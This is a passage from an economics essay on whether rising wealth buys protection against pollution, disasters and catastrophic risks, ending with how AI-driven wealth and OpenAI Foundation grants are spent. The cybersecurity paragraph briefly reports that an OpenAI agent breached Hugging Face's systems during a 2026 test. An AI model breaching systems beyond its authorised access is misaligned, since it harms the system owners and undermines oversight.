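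*A note on 'the simple analytics of the Environmental Kuznets Curve'* (2006) corrects the general claim that economies of scale in cleaning are enough by themselves. They must also be larger than any economies of scale in making the pollution. Cars and houses are another difficulty, because millions of small sources can't share one large filter.

When Andreoni and Levinson's model includes many people, each ignores the harm their pollution does to everyone else. Pollution still rises and then falls as income grows, but there is too much of it at every level of income. Falling pollution therefore doesn't show that a society is doing enough, and Andreoni and Levinson don't conclude that governments can leave the problem to growth.

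### What cleaner air cost

Spending on pollution control helps show whether rich societies bought clean air as a luxury or got it cheaply. *The Green Solow model* (Brock and Taylor, 2010) reports that American sulfur dioxide emissions fell from about 32 million tons in 1973 to 17 million in 2001. Total spending on pollution control rose quickly as a share of GDP until 1975, then stayed roughly level until the data end in 1995. Controlling the main air pollutants cost only about half a percent of GDP. European countries also cut emissions sharply, and spent an average of 1 to 2 percent of GDP on pollution control.

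In Stokey's model, the share of potential output that society gives up to limit pollution keeps growing and eventually approaches 100 percent. In the United States after 1975, by contrast, pollution control took a constant share of a growing income, so it was not a luxury good, yet the air still got much cleaner.

The timing doesn't fit a sudden clean-up either. In the United States, emissions per dollar of output had been falling since at least 1948, about 25 years before total emissions of sulfur dioxide and carbon monoxide peaked. If the country had ignored pollution until the 1970s, emissions per dollar would have stayed constant until then. Earlier rules may explain some of the decline, because cities such as Pittsburgh and Los Angeles were fighting smoke and smog before the federal government acted.

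Brock and Taylor explain the record with a model in which society always spends the same share of output on pollution control and the technology steadily improves:

growth of emissions ≈ growth of output − yearly fall in emissions per unit of output

In the model, an economy that is still building up its capital grows fast, so its emissions rise. Later, emissions fall because growth slows and improvements in technology cut emissions faster than growth adds to them. This happens even if people don't come to care more about the environment as they get richer.

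Stern finds the model unsatisfying because it doesn't explain why the share stays constant. It also relies on poorer countries growing faster than rich ones, which they haven't reliably done. But growth plays a similar role in Stern's own reading of the evidence, in which rapid growth in middle-income countries overwhelms efforts to reduce pollution, while growth in wealthy countries is slow enough for those efforts to succeed.

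If slow growth helped rich countries clean up, rapid growth driven by AI could undo some of the benefit. European emissions of nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds per unit of output fell by roughly 4 to 5 percent a year. If they fall by 4.5 percent a year, an economy that grows by 2 percent a year cuts its total emissions by 23 percent in a decade. If the economy grew by 10 percent a year, the rate Jones considers for AI, its emissions would rise by 64 percent. The extra income alone would not prevent this, but AI could if it improved clean technology equally fast.

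### Knowledge and rules

Better technology doesn't rule out a role for income. Richer voters may have demanded the rules that gave companies a reason to develop cleaner methods, and those methods may then have kept costs down. Hilton and Levinson's study of leaded gasoline in 48 countries from 1972 to 1992 gives some evidence for this. Richer countries burned more gasoline, but after 1983 they put much less lead in each gallon. Together, these effects made lead emissions rise and then fall as income increased.

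Before 1983, lead emissions increased with income. The decline at higher incomes appeared only once the damage lead does to health was widely known. Economies of scale can't easily explain this, because they should have had the same effect before 1983. New evidence seems to have led governments to act, with richer ones acting more strongly.

### How reliable the curve is

Most later studies fit an equation in which the logarithm of pollution depends on the logarithm of income and on its square. If b₁ and b₂ are the two coefficients, pollution peaks at an income of:

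e^(−b₁/(2·b₂))

Because the ratio is an exponent, small errors in it have large effects on the estimated peak. With b₁ at 4 and b₂ at −0.20, the peak comes at about $22,000. If b₂ is −0.19 instead, the peak moves to about $37,000, and if b₂ is −0.21, to about $14,000. For a country at an income of $22,000, a 5 percent error in one coefficient can therefore move the predicted peak from now to after its income has grown by more than 60 percent.

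The equation also assumes that all countries respond to income in the same way. Stern concludes that most estimates of the curve are not statistically robust. *Economic growth and environmental quality*, a meta-analysis of 588 estimates, found that the data, the statistical method and the measure of environmental damage all significantly affected whether a curve appeared and where it peaked.

Stern's own analysis, which compares countries' long-run growth rates, distinguishes the concentration of pollutants in city air from countries' total emissions. Economic growth raised sulfur and carbon emissions at every level of income, but sulfur emissions also tended to fall over time for reasons unrelated to growth, so a rich country's total could still decline. Growth did eventually reduce the concentration of particles in the air, though in the later published version of the paper this happened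 only at very high incomes. The distinction matters because a city's air can improve when a factory builds a taller chimney or moves away, even if it emits as much as before.

Pollution might also have fallen in rich countries because they moved their dirty industries abroad. Andreoni and Levinson point out that poor countries couldn't all repeat this, since the poorest would have no poorer country to move theirs to. However, Brock and Taylor report that changes in what a country makes, which include moving production abroad, played at most a small part in the reductions. Stern likewise doesn't think relocation explains much of the fall in pollution per unit of output in developed countries. Most of that fall came from producing similar things more cleanly.

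### Carbon dioxide

Smoke and dirty water harm people near the source, often within days, so a city that cleans up its smoke keeps much of the benefit. Carbon dioxide spreads around the world and does most of its damage decades later, so most of the benefit of a country's emissions cuts goes to people in other countries and future generations.

Rich countries have been much slower to cut carbon. In the United States, most other major air pollutants had peaked by the 1970s, but carbon dioxide kept rising until the recession of 2008. By then, carbon per dollar of output had been falling for 60 years, but more slowly than output grew. Since the recession, emissions have fallen in the United States and much of Europe while their economies have grown. In many of these countries, emissions have fallen even when the carbon emitted abroad to make their imports is included.

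Economists disagree about whether greenhouse gas emissions follow a Kuznets curve. A meta-analysis of 588 estimates found no evidence that they do. More recently, *Environmental Kuznets curve and green regulation* (Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues, 2025) used data from about 190 countries between 1989 and 2022 and found that carbon emissions peak at an income of about $25,000 per person. Other recent estimates range from under $5,000 to more than $43,000, though they don't all measure income in the same prices. Brock and Taylor cite estimates from the 1990s that range from $35,000 to more than $8 million.

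The newer data are more likely to show a peak because they cover years in which many rich countries cut emissions. But those countries were also adopting climate policies and cheaper clean energy, so a peak at high incomes may partly reflect the policies and technology available at the time. Bettarelli and colleagues found that stricter climate policies make the curve lower and flatter, so two countries with the same income can have quite different emissions.

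Even a real peak in emissions may come too late, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Warming depends on total emissions over time, and a country past its peak is still adding to that total. In *Economic Growth, Carrying Capacity, and the Environment*, Arrow, Bolin, Costanza and colleagues (1995) took the curve as evidence that some societies had reformed their institutions to make polluters account for the damage. But they warned that it didn't show that every society would do so, or would do so in time to prevent irreversible harm.

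### What people would pay for nature

Surveys provide a more direct test of whether the environment is a luxury. *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2023) collects 396 studies from 74 countries that asked people what they would pay for benefits such as clean air, flood protection or wildlife. The paper compares the average payment with the average income in 735 cases and estimates an income elasticity of willingness to pay of 0.59 (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.72).

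| Benefit | Income elasticity |
|---|---|
| Water purification and waste treatment | 0.43 |
| Air quality | 0.52 |
| Protection from natural hazards | 0.52 |
| Climate | 0.76 |
| Biodiversity | 0.77 |

By these estimates, the environment is not a luxury good. On average, people with an income of about $38,000 would pay $164 a year, or 0.43 percent of income. If income rose tenfold and the elasticity stayed at 0.59, they would pay about $640 a year, or 0.17 percent of income.

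The richest quarter of the sample is an exception, with an elasticity of 1.91. If that elasticity held for a tenfold rise in income from the same starting point, people would pay 3.5 percent of their income. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.9 to 3.0, and the elasticity for the whole richer half was only 0.71. Still, the higher elasticity among the richest contrasts with surveys on the value of life, where the elasticity seems to fall as people get richer.

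These studies share many weaknesses with the value-of-life surveys. The prices a survey mentions may also influence rich and poor alike, which would make the elasticity look too low. The comparison is mostly between different populations, not one population growing richer, and it combines very different benefits, from a local park to lower carbon emissions.

Scarcity can also raise the value people place on nature. Drupp and colleagues estimate that the benefits of nature shrank by about 1 percent a year from 1993 to 2016, while world income per person grew by 1.8 percent a year. In their model, the value of each remaining unit rises by the elasticity times the difference between the two growth rates, or about 1.7 percent a year, almost as fast as income. People may therefore spend a nearly constant share of income on protecting something they don't treat as a luxury, because growth keeps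 making it scarcer. Spending on safety could follow the same pattern if growth keeps adding danger.

### Which dangers resemble smoke

*The Ups and Downs of the Environmental Kuznets Curve* suggests that the same rise and fall may occur wherever something desirable has an undesirable side effect. Societies controlled the kinds of pollution that people noticed early, that hurt people who could pay to stop them, and that engineers could remove at low cost, so wealth is likely to reduce other side effects that share these features. Societies could also learn from their mistakes, because smog killed only some of the people in a city and the survivors could write better rules.

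| Danger | Warning before the worst | Who benefits from prevention | Technical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur dioxide and smoke | Frequent and visible | Mostly people nearby | Filters, cleaner fuel |
| Carbon dioxide | Gradual, with long delays | Everyone, mostly later | Clean energy |
| Pandemics | Smaller outbreaks | Everyone, including those who pay | Vaccines, detection, cleaner indoor air |
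| Nuclear war | Crises and near misses | Everyone, including rivals | None that removes the danger |
| Dangerous new technology | Uncertain | Everyone, including rivals | Often unknown |

Natural pandemics are the catastrophic risk most like ordinary pollution. They are partly a side effect of travel and farming, and smaller outbreaks give warning of larger ones. Many countermeasures, such as vaccines and cleaner indoor air, also protect against everyday disease, so a country that invests in them gets some benefit even if no pandemic comes. But the worst pandemics are so rare that voters cannot see the results of prevention as they could see cleaner air, so greater wealth is less likely to lead to enough prevention.

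Nuclear risk differs from air pollution because an arsenal's danger is what deters enemies. A power station can remove sulfur from its exhaust and still sell the same electricity, but a government can't make its arsenal harmless and still use it as a deterrent. Better command systems can make accidents less likely, but the remaining risk depends on relations between rivals, which economies of scale and better filters don't improve.

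Whether wealth makes new technologies safer depends on the kind of harm. Wealth may well reduce frequent, limited accidents in laboratories or automated systems, since companies and regulators can study each one. Governments removed lead from gasoline after doctors had shown that it harmed people, but by then millions had breathed it for decades. An engineered pathogen or an uncontrollable AI might cause harm without any earlier accidents to study.

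## What rich countries spend on preventing disasters and catastrophes

Floods and storms are more like smoke than nuclear war, because they recur, survivors can learn from them, and engineers know many ways to limit the harm. If wealth leads societies to buy protection, the effect should be easy to find here. Rarer dangers, such as severe pandemics and asteroid strikes, are a harder test.

### Deaths from natural disasters

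In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, Matthew Kahn (2005) compared 73 countries between 1980 and 2002 and found that rich countries had about as many natural disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths from them. His estimates imply that a country of 100 million people would have roughly 760 fewer disaster deaths a year if its income per person rose from $2,000 to $14,000. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths, so part of the apparent effect of wealth may be due to good government.

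Later studies cover more disasters and adjust for the number of people exposed. *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards* (Formetta and Feyen, 2019) examined 16,412 floods, storms, heatwaves and other weather disasters from 1980 to 2016. For each disaster, it divided the number of deaths by the number of people living in the area. Between the 1980s and the decade to 2016, this death rate fell 6.5-fold, and losses as a share of the local economy fell almost fivefold. The death rate was still 4.4 times higher in the poorer half of the study's country groups than in the richer half.

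The newest test uses data on regions within countries. Teber, Sippel and colleagues (2026), in *Inequality in human development amplifies climate-related disaster risk*, matched 7,061 disasters in 154 countries to a local index of income, health and education. The median death rate fell by about 70 percent between 1990 and 2020. People in the least developed regions were 8.2 times as likely to die in a storm as people in the most developed ones, although the confidence interval runs from about 2 to 23. The storms and floods recorded as disasters in developed regions were, on average, more intense, so milder weather doesn't explain the difference.

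Both papers also suggest that additional wealth brings less protection as countries grow richer. Formetta and Feyen found that vulnerability falls fastest at the lowest incomes. According to Teber and colleagues, by 2020 regions with medium and high development had death rates close to those of the most developed regions, while rates in the least developed regions were still three to five times higher. This pattern fits Katzman's doubt that additional wealth would make already wealthy places much safer. If AI makes rich countries richer still, the historical fall in disaster deaths gives little reason to expect another large fall there. The same wealth could save many lives if it reached poor countries.

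### Damage that grows with income

Wealth also changes where people live and what they own. As incomes first rise, people move to cities on coasts and rivers, and the move may be worth the extra danger. Kellenberg and Mobarak (2008), in *Does rising income increase or decrease damage risk from natural disasters?*, argue that such choices can make risk rise before it falls. Using data on many countries over time, they estimated the income at which each risk peaks:

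| Hazard | GDP per person at the peak |
|---|---|
| Landslides | $3,360 |
| Windstorms | $4,688 |
| Floods | $5,044 |
| Earthquakes, extreme temperatures | No rise and fall |

They find no such curve for earthquakes and extreme temperatures, where people's choices have less influence on their exposure. All three peaks occur at incomes far below any rich country's, so by these estimates rich countries passed them long ago.

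Other studies are less reassuring about financial losses. *Economic development and losses due to natural disasters* (Schumacher and Strobl, 2008) finds the same rise and fall in losses where the natural hazard is low or moderate, but the reverse in high-hazard countries, where losses fall at first and then rise as the country develops. *High-income does not protect against hurricane losses* finds that relative hurricane losses in the United States grow more than in proportion to income per person. Under unchecked climate change, its projected loss per hurricane, relative to national GDP, triples by the end of the century if the model separates the effect of income from that of population, but falls slightly if it does not.

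Hallegatte, in *An exploration of the link between development, economic growth, and natural risk*, argues that a society can protect itself better and still lose more. As a city grows, better flood defenses become worth their cost, so floods become rarer. But people then put more buildings and machines behind the defenses, so a flood that gets through destroys more. In the model, average yearly losses grow faster than income in poor economies and more slowly in rich ones. Hallegatte expects disasters to become fewer but costlier.

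This result makes it harder to draw conclusions about catastrophes from ordinary disasters. A society may respond sensibly to each risk it faces and have a good safety record, but still suffer rare events larger than any in that record.

### Relief and preparedness

Governments spend money on relief after disasters and on preparedness before them. The argument that wealth buys prevention depends on preparedness spending. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, separated the two in American federal accounts. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 dollars. Natural disasters did about $16.5 billion of damage a year over the same period.

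The table shows spending per person over the three years before each presidential election. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government gave large grants to fire departments, mostly to prepare for terrorism, so the last two columns show spending first without those grants and then with them.

| Election | Relief | Preparedness, without the grants | Preparedness, with the grants |
|---|---|---|---|
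| 1988 | $5.00 | $1.41 | $1.41 |
| 1992 | $7.20 | $1.00 | $1.02 |
| 1996 | $37.42 | $1.11 | $1.22 |
| 2000 | $34.50 | $1.59 | $1.75 |
| 2004 | $68.18 | $0.53 | $3.55 |

American income per person grew by roughly a third between 1988 and 2004. Spending on disaster relief grew almost fourteenfold, far more than rising income could plausibly explain. Spending on preparedness for natural disasters fell by more than 60 percent, or rose two and a half times if the grants are included. Officials at the federal disaster agency told Healy and Malhotra that spending shifted toward relief partly because critics had focused on how badly the government helped victims of the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew.

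Preparedness seems to have been the better use of money. Healy and Malhotra compared counties with themselves over time and found that a 1 percent increase in preparedness spending over eight years cut damage in the next four by about 0.1 percent. Because damage was so much larger than the preparedness budget, that small percentage means each extra dollar prevented $7.37 of damage in a single presidential term. The benefit continues in later terms, but Healy and Malhotra reduce it each time for interest and for wear on the levees and equipment. These reductions divide it by about 1.48 per term, so the total is:

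$7.37 ÷ (1.48 − 1) ≈ $15

The estimate is rough, and its statistical margin of error alone runs from about $3 to about $27. It is also an average, so if officials fund the most urgent projects first, additional spending would do less good per dollar. Even so, a return of $3 would justify a much larger budget. Relief spending had no detectable effect on later damage.

### What voters reward

To explain the imbalance, Healy and Malhotra examined how the president's party fared in each county in the five elections from 1988 to 2004. Where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points. At that rate, an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending won no detectable votes, even when the government started and finished the project within one term.

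Relief won votes when it went straight to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, but not when it paid for shared needs, such as clearing debris. Preparedness consists mostly of levees, training and other public goods, so it resembles the kind of relief that did not win votes.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute the conclusion that voters don't care about prevention. In 2021 they surveyed 2,932 American adults and reminded them that more spending might mean higher taxes. When asked to choose between prevention and relief, 69 percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Respondents then judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for one or the other. Extra spending on prevention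 gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as extra spending on relief.

People who say they favor prevention may not vote to fund it, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at state referendums. They found 11 between 1990 and 2022 in which legislatures asked voters to approve money solely for disaster preparedness. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all such referendums over a similar period. Eleven votes are few, and some took place soon after a disaster, when approval was more likely. Support for more prevention spending also fell after the pandemic, dropping 6.6 points on a 100-point scale between 2021 and 2023. That was about twice as much as support for relief did, though respondents still preferred prevention.

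The two sets of findings are compatible because Gilens and colleagues told respondents what each governor had done, whereas few voters in a real election know how much the president spent on levees. The press covers relief because relief follows a newsworthy event. Gilens and colleagues also cite a study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A politician who believes this has little reason to publicize prevention, so voters are less likely to hear about it and reward it.

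If this account is right, voters already want more prevention than they get, so the second premise fails at a different point from the one Healy and Malhotra identified. Greater wealth could make voters want prevention more, but the same lack of information and the same mistaken politicians would still stand in the way. Better publicity might do more than higher incomes to increase prevention, and referendums avoid part of the problem by putting the question directly to voters.

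### What Covid-19 cost

Covid-19 killed 1.3 million people in the United States. Jones puts the mortality rate at about 0.3 percent and notes that the country effectively spent nearly 4 percent of GDP to reduce the danger, as people cut back on work, travel and shopping. In an economy of about $21 trillion, that is more than $800 billion. Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount. He, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow had earlier assumed a mortality rate of 0.44 percent and calculated that Americans would have been willing to give up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the deaths.

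Some of the 4 percent came from business failures and supply shortages, which made no one safer. The rest shows that people in a rich country will make large sacrifices to survive once the danger is close. But someone who stays home during an epidemic gets much of the benefit personally, whereas a vaccine program for a virus that hasn't yet appeared is a public good. The response to Covid-19 is therefore better evidence for the first premise than for the second.

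Before the pandemic, funding fell for the main US federal program that helps state and local health departments prepare for emergencies. The program received $939 million in 2003 and $675 million in 2020, according to Trust for America's Health, a public health research group. American GDP almost doubled over those years, before adjusting for inflation, so the program's funding as a share of GDP fell by about 60 percent, to roughly 0.003 percent. Funding rose to $735 million by 2023, but the increase was smaller than inflation since 2020.

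The Biden administration's 2023 budget proposed spending much more: $88 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness, or about 0.07 percent of GDP a year. At that rate, the country would have taken more than 50 years to spend as much as it lost during Covid-19. Congress didn't pass the proposal. In 2025 the next administration wound down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth almost $500 million and gave notice that the United States would leave the World Health Organization.

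### Budgets for shared dangers

International spending on pandemics rose after Covid-19. In 2022 governments set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to help poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks. The World Bank and the World Health Organization had estimated that preparing properly would take an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding. The fund's first round of pledges totaled about $2 billion, which would cover that need for a little over two months.

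The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans the development of biological weapons, receives far less money. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) put its yearly budget at $1.4 million, less than an average McDonald's restaurant costs to run. The convention's support unit had three staff until its members agreed in 2022 to add a fourth. The organization that enforces the ban on chemical weapons employs about 500 people.

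Income can't explain that difference, because largely the same governments pay for both. The chemical weapons treaty has an organization whose inspectors can visit factories, while the biological weapons treaty has no inspection system. Negotiators tried to create one in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect its companies' secrets and its defensive research. A lack of money didn't stop the agreement, though a richer world could pay for inspectors more easily.

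Planetary defense, the effort to find and deflect asteroids that might hit Earth, has been more successful. NASA's inspector general reported that the agency's budget for it rose from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. By 2019 it was about $150 million. Between 2009 and 2019, American GDP grew by about half, without adjusting for inflation, while the asteroid budget grew more than thirtyfold. In 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a small asteroid by crashing into it.

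If income alone had driven the increase, the income elasticity of spending would have been about 9, almost twice the highest estimate for the VSL. Other causes are more plausible. Congress had ordered NASA to find most of the larger nearby asteroids, and in 2013 a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people. An asteroid search also suits a single country because it is cheap, threatens no rival, and gives the agency a result to show with each discovery. Even after the increase, the program cost less than 0.001 percent of GDP.

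Spending on AI safety and alignment research is also tiny. Growiec and Prettner put it at close to zero percent of world GDP. In their model, a planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to remove the risk from AI, even if the probability of disaster were at the low end of AI experts' estimates.

These budgets don't rise and fall together, as they would if wealth were the main influence on all of them. In the same country, asteroid spending rose sharply and emergency health grants shrank while income was growing. Treaties, recent scares and the costs to particular industries seem to explain more of the variation than income does. Income might still raise overall spending over a longer period, but data from a few programs over 10 or 20 years isn't enough to tell.

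### What the government's own rules would justify

American agencies use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies this method to events that would kill at least 5 billion people.

They start with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10 percent risk from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is:

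1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

Spread evenly over the century, this risk is about 1.85 percent per decade. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion people would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of dying in one over the next decade is about 1 percent. Shulman and Thornley point out that this is around ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They then consider a package of measures costing up to $400 billion over the decade, or about 0.14 percent of GDP a year. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics, safer laboratories and better methods for tracing an engineered pathogen to its makers. They expect the package to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. In a population of 340 million Americans, that would prevent almost 190,000 expected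 deaths. If preventing each death is worth $10 million, the benefit would be about $1.9 trillion, nearly five times the maximum cost.

Shulman and Thornley's own figure is $646 billion because they chose cautious assumptions, to see whether the package would still pass a cost-benefit test. About four-fifths of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive at the time of the calculation. The case therefore doesn't rest on concern for future generations, and it excludes lives saved in other countries.

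At $646 billion, the benefit is only 1.6 times the cost. A finance ministry might reasonably want a higher ratio, since public projects often cost more and achieve less than their planners expect. If the package reduced the risk only half as much as Shulman and Thornley assume, it would fail their cautious test, although it would still pass at $10 million per life. The risk estimates are also matters of judgment, and there is no past catastrophe of this size to check them against. Shulman and Thornley reply that many measures would be worthwhile even if the risk were considerably lower.

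If these estimates are even roughly right, the package is already worth its cost by the standards the United States uses for roads and air pollution, yet the government hasn't funded it. A tenfold rise in income would increase the value of a statistical life, and with it the package's estimated benefits. But agencies apply cost-benefit analysis mainly to regulations they have decided to consider, and Congress doesn't have to fund every measure whose benefits exceed its costs.

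### Costs that budgets leave out

Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against measuring a society's concern for safety by its spending on safety programs, because budgets omit the consumption that people give up under regulation. For example, a government that bans a dangerous experiment spends almost nothing on the ban, and whatever society gives up by not running the experiment doesn't appear in any budget.

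Catastrophe budgets leave out much of what a country gives up for safety. Americans gave up 4 percent of GDP during Covid-19, hundreds of times more than any yearly preparedness grant, and almost none of it went through programs labeled "preparedness." Rules on nuclear power stations, new drugs and laboratories also raise costs and delay products. A country could therefore hold its catastrophe budgets flat while giving up a growing share of its potential consumption for safety.

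It is much harder to say how much of this forgone consumption protects anyone from a catastrophe. Most safety rules deal with ordinary accidents and pollution, and economists can't observe the products that a ban prevented. A costly rule may also do little good. Strict licensing of nuclear power stations, for example, doesn't make a nuclear war less likely. Such costs are evidence for the argument only if they have grown faster than income and fall on activities that could cause a catastrophe.

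Regulation also can't replace every kind of spending. A ban on risky experiments lowers the chance that a laboratory will release a new virus, but it does nothing about a virus that jumps from animals to people. Stopping such a virus takes vaccines, protective equipment and early detection, and somebody has to pay for them before an outbreak starts.

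## Who receives AI-driven wealth and what it has paid for so far

Whether AI wealth pays for protection depends on who gets it and how soon. So far it has largely taken the form of shares in a few companies, whose owners are not the people who vote on pandemic budgets. The growth models leave out this difference because they treat society as one household that becomes richer as a whole.

### When owners get rich and voters don't

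American workers' share of income was falling before AI could do much of their work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, labor's share in nonfarm businesses fell from about 63 percent in 2000 to about 54 percent in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947.

AI could push labor's share of income much lower. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) finds that wages may rise forever if some tasks always stay too complex for machines, but collapse if machines can eventually do everything. Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) finds that wages would settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labor's share would approach zero. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that once AI can replace workers, wealth will concentrate among those who own and save the most unless governments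 tax capital heavily.

If output rose tenfold while labor's share fell from 54 to 5.4 percent, workers as a group would earn the same as they do now, and owners would earn about 21 times their current income.

How this affects the demand for safety depends on the income elasticity of willingness to pay. The table considers 100 households that start with equal incomes and whose total income rises tenfold. It compares splitting the gain equally with giving all of it to one household.

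| Income elasticity | Total willingness to pay, equal gains | Total willingness to pay, one household gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.5 times as high | 1.4 times as high |
| 1 | 10 times as high | 10 times as high |
| 1.5 | 32 times as high | 271 times as high |

If safety is a luxury, concentrating the wealth greatly raises the total amount households would pay for it, but nearly all of the total comes from one household. The other 99 would pay no more than before, so a government that follows the typical voter has no new reason to act. The rich household might fund pandemic prevention alone, since it would benefit even if nobody else contributed. But it would consider only its own survival, so it might prefer to spend the money on a remote house and a private doctor.

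Voters whose incomes stall could still come to want more prevention, because other people would pay most of the cost. Suppose a program costs $200 per person and the government funds it with a flat income tax. A voter who earns the average income of $50,000 and would pay at most $100 for the program opposes it. If the average then rises to $500,000 while this voter's income stays the same, the voter's share of the cost falls to $20, and the voter supports the program. The voter changes sides because the price fell, not because of a wealth effect. The government must also be able to tax the owners, who may move their money abroad or lobby against the tax.

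### Rules written for a smaller economy

In October 1948, smog killed 20 people in the steel town of Donora, Pennsylvania. Congress passed the first federal law on air pollution in 1955, but the law mainly funded research. National limits came 22 years after the deaths, with the Clean Air Act of 1970. By then, American output per person had grown by about two-thirds.

If AI multiplied output tenfold in a decade, the economy would grow by two-thirds in a little over two years. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, now runs a grant program at its nonprofit foundation. He writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that societies took millennia to make fire safe and decades to make electricity safe, but have only years for AI.

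Rules also go out of date faster when the economy grows faster. At 2 percent growth, a 20-year-old rule was written for an economy about two-thirds of today's size. If the economy grows tenfold in a decade, a five-year-old rule was written for an economy less than a third as large.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 0.1 percent a year and rises in proportion to output, reaching 1 percent after the decade of rapid growth. The chance of a catastrophe during that decade is about 4 percent. If effective safeguards take another 20 years, the total risk rises to 21 percent. An economy that grew by 2 percent a year and never added safeguards would face a total risk of about 37 percent before reaching the same output. But it would take 116 years to get there, which would give lawmakers far more time to respond. Fast growth is therefore safer only if safeguards follow soon after the increase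 in wealth.

### When protection gets cheaper

AI may also reduce the cost of safety. A country that always spends 0.1 percent of its income on prevention gets 20 times as much protection if its income rises tenfold and the price of each safeguard halves. Safety doesn't have to take a growing share of income for this to happen. American air became cleaner in much the same way, as pollution control took a constant share of income while the technology improved.

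The OpenAI Foundation has given $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, to expand a system for detecting pandemics early and get results faster. A standard laboratory test looks for a particular pathogen, so it can miss a new one. SecureBio is building a system that sequences all the genetic material in samples of wastewater and nasal swabs. It argues that the world needs defenses that don't depend on any one company's safeguards.

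AI companies also offer their models to people who work on defense. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it would give vetted developers and US government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology. Such a model might shorten the search for a vaccine, but people still have to run trials and build factories, and AI speeds up that work less.

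Attackers' costs may fall too. Zaremba acknowledges that tools that speed up biological research could make it easier to create harmful pathogens. If AI halves the cost of defending against an attack but cuts the cost of launching one by 90%, people may end up less safe. Better defenses could also tempt AI developers to release more dangerous models.

Cybersecurity already shows both effects. During a test in July 2026, an OpenAI agent breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion in tools, training and technical help, initially for operators of essential services in the United States. The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026) describes the commitment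 as subsidized access to OpenAI's own security tools. The tools may well make hospitals safer, but a discount on a company's own product can cost the company much less than its stated value.

### What the OpenAI Foundation has paid for

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to shares. These figures come from a tax filing that *The New York Times* obtained, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation awarded about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held. Of this, $40.5 million went to 208 community organizations, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, so almost none of the first year's giving was for preventing catastrophes.

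The OpenAI Foundation received most of this wealth only in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured, and it can't spend shares until it sells them. It isn't legally a private foundation, so it is exempt from the American rule that private foundations pay out about 5 percent of their assets a year. On $167 billion, the rule would require more than $8 billion a year.

At the restructuring, the foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience," its name for protecting society against the risks of AI. That December, the Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) noted that the foundation hadn't said how quickly it would give the money away. In March 2026, the foundation pledged to spend $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least this much over the next year, including early payments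 toward the $25 billion, so the two sums overlap.

Grants have since grown quickly. By early December, the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's Chinese news brief *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*. The table lists the foundation's largest announced programs of 2026. The figures for Alzheimer's and economic research come from the technology newsletter Sources. Those for health data come from Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026), and those for community groups come from the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

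| Program | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Economic futures | $250 million | Research on jobs and prosperity |
| AI Resilience | Over $130 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI model safety, young people |
| Public Data for Health | Over $125 million | Datasets for medical research |
| AI for Alzheimer's | $100 million | Medical research |
| People-First AI Fund | $50 million | Community services, arts, local journalism |

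AI Resilience makes up about a fifth of the total, and the foundation was still finalizing those grants when it announced the figure in June. One of the program's four areas is AI's effect on young people, so less than a fifth of the listed money is for preventing catastrophes, and medical research gets more. A society that values survival more might well choose this mix, because Alzheimer's and pandemics both kill people, but only the pandemic money supports the argument about neglected catastrophes.

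But small sums can matter in a neglected field. The resilience grants total more than 90 times the yearly budget Ord reported for the Biological Weapons Convention.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

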